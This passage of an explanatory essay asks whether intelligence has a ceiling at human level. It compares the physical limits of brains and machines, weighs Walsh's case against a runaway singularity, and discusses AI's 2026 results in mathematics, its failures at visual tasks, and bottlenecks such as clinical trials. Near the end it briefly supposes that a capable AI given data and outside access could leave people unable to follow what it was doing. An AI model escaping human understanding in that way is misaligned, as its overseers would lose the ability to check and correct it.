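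That is weaker evidence than it seems, because some people might have healthier brains overall, and each brain could still face a trade-off between attention and memory. Similarly, people with bigger houses tend to have bigger cars, even though nobody can spend the same money on both.

Kaura's point about flexibility is stronger. If a good memory gets in the way of creative thinking, people can't switch it off. An artificial system might be able to turn parts of itself on and off to suit the task, which would make the trade-off temporary. Each person also has to learn the same things from scratch, and people can combine what they know only through language, which is slow and vague.

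Some limits do not depend on biology, however. A reader with a background in statistics commented that sorting a list requires a minimum number of comparisons (roughly 20 million for a million items), and that there is a limit to how much anyone can learn from a given amount of noisy data. These limits apply to every algorithm, but they also apply to brains, so they are no reason to expect machines to stop at human-level intelligence.

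### Which biological constraints carry over?

| Constraint | Effect on brains | Does it bind machines? |
|---|---|---|
| Food energy | An animal must feed its brain even in a famine | In altered form: machines need electricity, which costs money and may be in short supply |
| Birth | A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis | No |
| Childhood | Every brain takes years to grow and learn | In altered form: training takes time, data and energy, but engineers can copy a trained system |
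| Signal speed | The fastest axons carry signals at about 100 metres per second | In altered form: the speed of light is the limit, and it is three million times as high |
| Noise | Random openings of ion channels make very thin axons useless | In altered form: noise also disturbs very small transistors, but engineers can add error correction |
| Wiring volume | White matter takes up more of the brain as it grows | In altered form: larger computers need more and longer connections, but don't have to fit in a skull |
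| Heat | Blood must carry heat away | Yes: computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, which their owners have to remove |

Most of these constraints apply to artificial intelligence in some form, but at very different values. Energy use differs even more than signal speed. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the computing hardware at Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in September 2026, can draw about 946 megawatts, as much as 47 million brains at 20 watts each. By November, a site called New Carlisle had overtaken it, with 1,037 megawatts. Cooling also takes power, and Epoch AI assumes that a site's total power at its peak is 1.2 to 1.4 times what the computers draw.

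This comparison is only about energy. A machine that uses 47 million times as much power as a person should not be expected to be 47 million times as intelligent, and a data centre may run many separate jobs at once. But the comparison does show that the food supply of a Pleistocene hominin has little to do with how much energy a machine can use.

Machines may still have something like a fitness optimum, because a company will stop enlarging its AI systems when the next increase would cost more than it would earn. If AI systems stopped growing for that reason, their size would be no better evidence of a limit on intelligence than human skull size is.

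### Superhuman but not runaway

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016) predicted that AI would reach superhuman intelligence in 30 or 40 years. He doubted that this would lead to a "technological singularity", in which a machine redesigns itself to be more intelligent and its intelligence then grows exponentially. He saw no reason to think that humans are at or near the limit of intelligence, or that the limit must be far beyond us.

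He argues that a dog that thought much faster would still be unlikely to play chess, so the faster signals in the table wouldn't by themselves make a machine intelligent. He also argues that a machine could improve itself forever without its ability ever passing a certain level. If its first redesign raises its ability from 100 to 150, and each later gain is half the size of the one before, its ability goes to 175, 187.5 and so on, but never reaches 200.

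The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends on the size of the first gain and on how fast the gains shrink. With a first gain of 1,000 instead of 50, the same machine would approach 2,100. Walsh had no measurements of either quantity, so his argument shows only that a runaway is not inevitable.

Walsh also objects to treating human intelligence as a special point. Copernicus showed that the Earth is not the centre of the universe, and Darwin showed that we are close relatives of the apes. Walsh is arguing against the claim that AI will start to improve rapidly as soon as it passes the human level, but the objection applies equally to the claim that AI cannot pass that level.

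### What did AI achieve in 2026?

By the end of 2026, machines had far surpassed the best humans in at least one demanding field. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes the leading AI systems as superhuman at solving open mathematical problems. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that was arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

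In October, OpenAI released a model's results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of them and solved special cases of another 27%, at a cost of very roughly $100 to $1,000 each. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so the model was not just searching for exceptions to other people's conjectures. But it made publishable progress on fewer than one in ten of the approximately 4,000 problems OpenAI tried it on.

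Some of this success may come from the breadth of the model's knowledge. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised a favourite trick from his own work in the solutions to two unrelated problems. No human mathematician has time to learn every field's tricks and try them on every other field's problems.

These results contradict the idea that no possible mind can outperform the best humans. They also answer Kelly's question for mathematical reasoning, where humans are evidently not the limit. They don't refute Hoel, who denies only that one system can be superhuman at everything.

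Mach ­ines' proofs also have no bearing on most of the limits that scientists have calculated for brains, such as the best brain size for raising children, the 3,500 cubic centimetres at which a primate brain might stop improving, and the minimum thickness of an axon. They are also consistent with Cannell's estimate that brains do nearly as much computing per joule as conventional machines ever could, because a data centre uses far more energy than a brain does.

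The same generation of models still fails at things that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Oran Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Small, random error rates would produce much of this drop, since a model with an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right would get four in a row right about 89% of the time.

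However, visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people can answer easily, also found consistent weaknesses in current models.

These failures are evidence about how engineers currently build and train models. They can't be evidence of a physical limit, because a human brain can count coffee mugs on 20 watts. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect even very capable AI systems to make mistakes that few humans would make, because the systems work so differently from us. Humans fall for optical illusions, but nobody takes this as proof that we lack general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also caution that excellent results in one field don't show that a system is good at everything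 else.

### How far does neuroscientists' authority extend?

Neuroscientists are experts on how fast axons carry signals, how much energy they use and how thin they can be. When Simon Laughlin says that an axon below a certain width becomes too noisy, his view deserves much more weight than a programmer's. Neuroscientists have also established some facts relevant to AI, such as that human-level intelligence can run on about 20 watts, which no one could have learned from computers.

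A claim that machines can't be much more intelligent than people needs further premises about chips, algorithms and training data. Knowing a great deal about neurons is little help with these, just as knowing why no horse will ever run at 200 kilometres per hour is little help in working out how fast a car can go.

Hoel is a neuroscientist, but his case against superintelligence is based on evolutionary theory and the mathematics of learning. It uses no measurements of neurons, so his training is little reason to trust the conclusion. Laughlin, who studies the limits of neurons, doubts that even brains have a hard limit.

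AI researchers know more about what machines can do, but they also have no proven method for finding the limits of intelligence, and most have no special knowledge of how efficient brains are. No single field covers the question, so the arguments matter more than the job titles of the people making them.

### If there is no ceiling at human level, is superintelligence near?

The failure of these arguments doesn't imply that anyone will soon build a machine far above the human level. Such a machine could be physically possible and still be a long way off, as cities on Mars are.

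Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, divides the belief in imminent superintelligence into several claims. Its supporters expect AI to automate most of the work of building better AI within a few years. They think this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human at virtually every cognitive task, and that these systems will transform the world very soon afterwards. Someone can accept that AI will keep becoming more capable and more important but doubt that this will happen so fast or on such a large scale.

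The absence of a human-level ceiling supports the claim that AI can surpass human intelligence, but not any claim about when. The timing of superintelligence depends on how fast AI progresses, which people have to estimate from evidence about AI research.

The mathematical results in this evidence suggest that progress can be very fast. Walsh's forecast of 30 or 40 years, made only a decade earlier, looks long by comparison. But mathematics may be an unusually favourable case, because a computer can check formal proofs, so a model can make many attempts and have each one checked. It is much harder to check automatically whether a business plan is wise or a research question is worth asking.

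Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. They have begun to test whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, which a rapid cycle of self-improvement would require. In the first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers.

These results describe models at one point in time, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests as models improve. They expect AI's capabilities to keep growing quickly. An agent might also speed up AI research a lot without writing a good paper on its own, for example by running experiments that people have designed. Still, success at proving theorems doesn't show that AI can do every part of improving AI.

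Even a huge increase in computing power brings little progress on some problems, such as finding a secret key by testing every possibility. Walsh notes that AI programs often avoid this difficulty with shortcuts that find good answers instead of perfect ones, but he thinks even the best shortcuts for some problems will be poor, however intelligent the system that looks for them.

### Does more intelligence bring proportionate power?

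A system far more intelligent than any person would not automatically be proportionally more powerful. Kevin Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. Physicists a thousand times as intelligent as today's would still need a particle collider to learn anything new about subatomic particles. Learning how cells age also requires experiments, and greater intelligence would not make the cells grow faster.

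Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new drug takes three years of research at a desk and seven years of trials in patients. If AI did the desk work ten times as fast, the total would fall from 10 years to 7.3. If it did the work a thousand times as fast, the desk work would take about a day, but the total would still be about 7 years. Going from ten times to a thousand times as fast would save less than four months, while halving the length of the trials would save three and a half years.

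Kapoor and colleagues use clinical trials as an example of the same problem. They expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on how quickly the technology improves. They still call AI transformative. Once a bottleneck is found, they think the next question is whether people can widen it, for instance by testing some drugs in computer simulations or by reforming the regulators.

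*AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, compares AI to electricity and the internet. Both transformed society, but according to Williams, they took decades to change how people live.

OpenAI's mathematical results of 2026 illustrate how far an AI's ability can exceed its practical effect. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he knows of no direct practical implications of any of them. One is a faster method for computing the Fourier transform, which engineers use constantly to process signals, but he doesn't expect anyone to use the new method soon. He also thinks that dismissing the results for this reason would be a mistake. He has no doubt that once mathematicians understand the new ideas, they will find uses for them, some of them practical.

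The drug example assumes that AI only speeds up the desk work. A more intelligent system might also choose better drugs to test, which would weaken the argument from bottlenecks. If better choices raised the success rate from one candidate in ten to three in ten, the same number of trials would produce three times as many drugs. Better reasoning can also reduce the number of experiments needed to answer a question.

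People may also remove some of the bottlenecks deliberately. Kaura expects us to give a capable system data, equipment and access to the outside world because we want its help with problems we can't solve ourselves. A system also doesn't have to improve exponentially to become dangerous. Slow or irregular progress could still leave people unable to follow what it was doing.

Intelligence therefore probably brings much more power in some fields than in others. Programming and mathematics happen almost entirely on computers, so a more capable system can produce results at once. Medicine, construction and farming depend on bodies, materials and seasons, so even a very intelligent machine would spend much of its time waiting.
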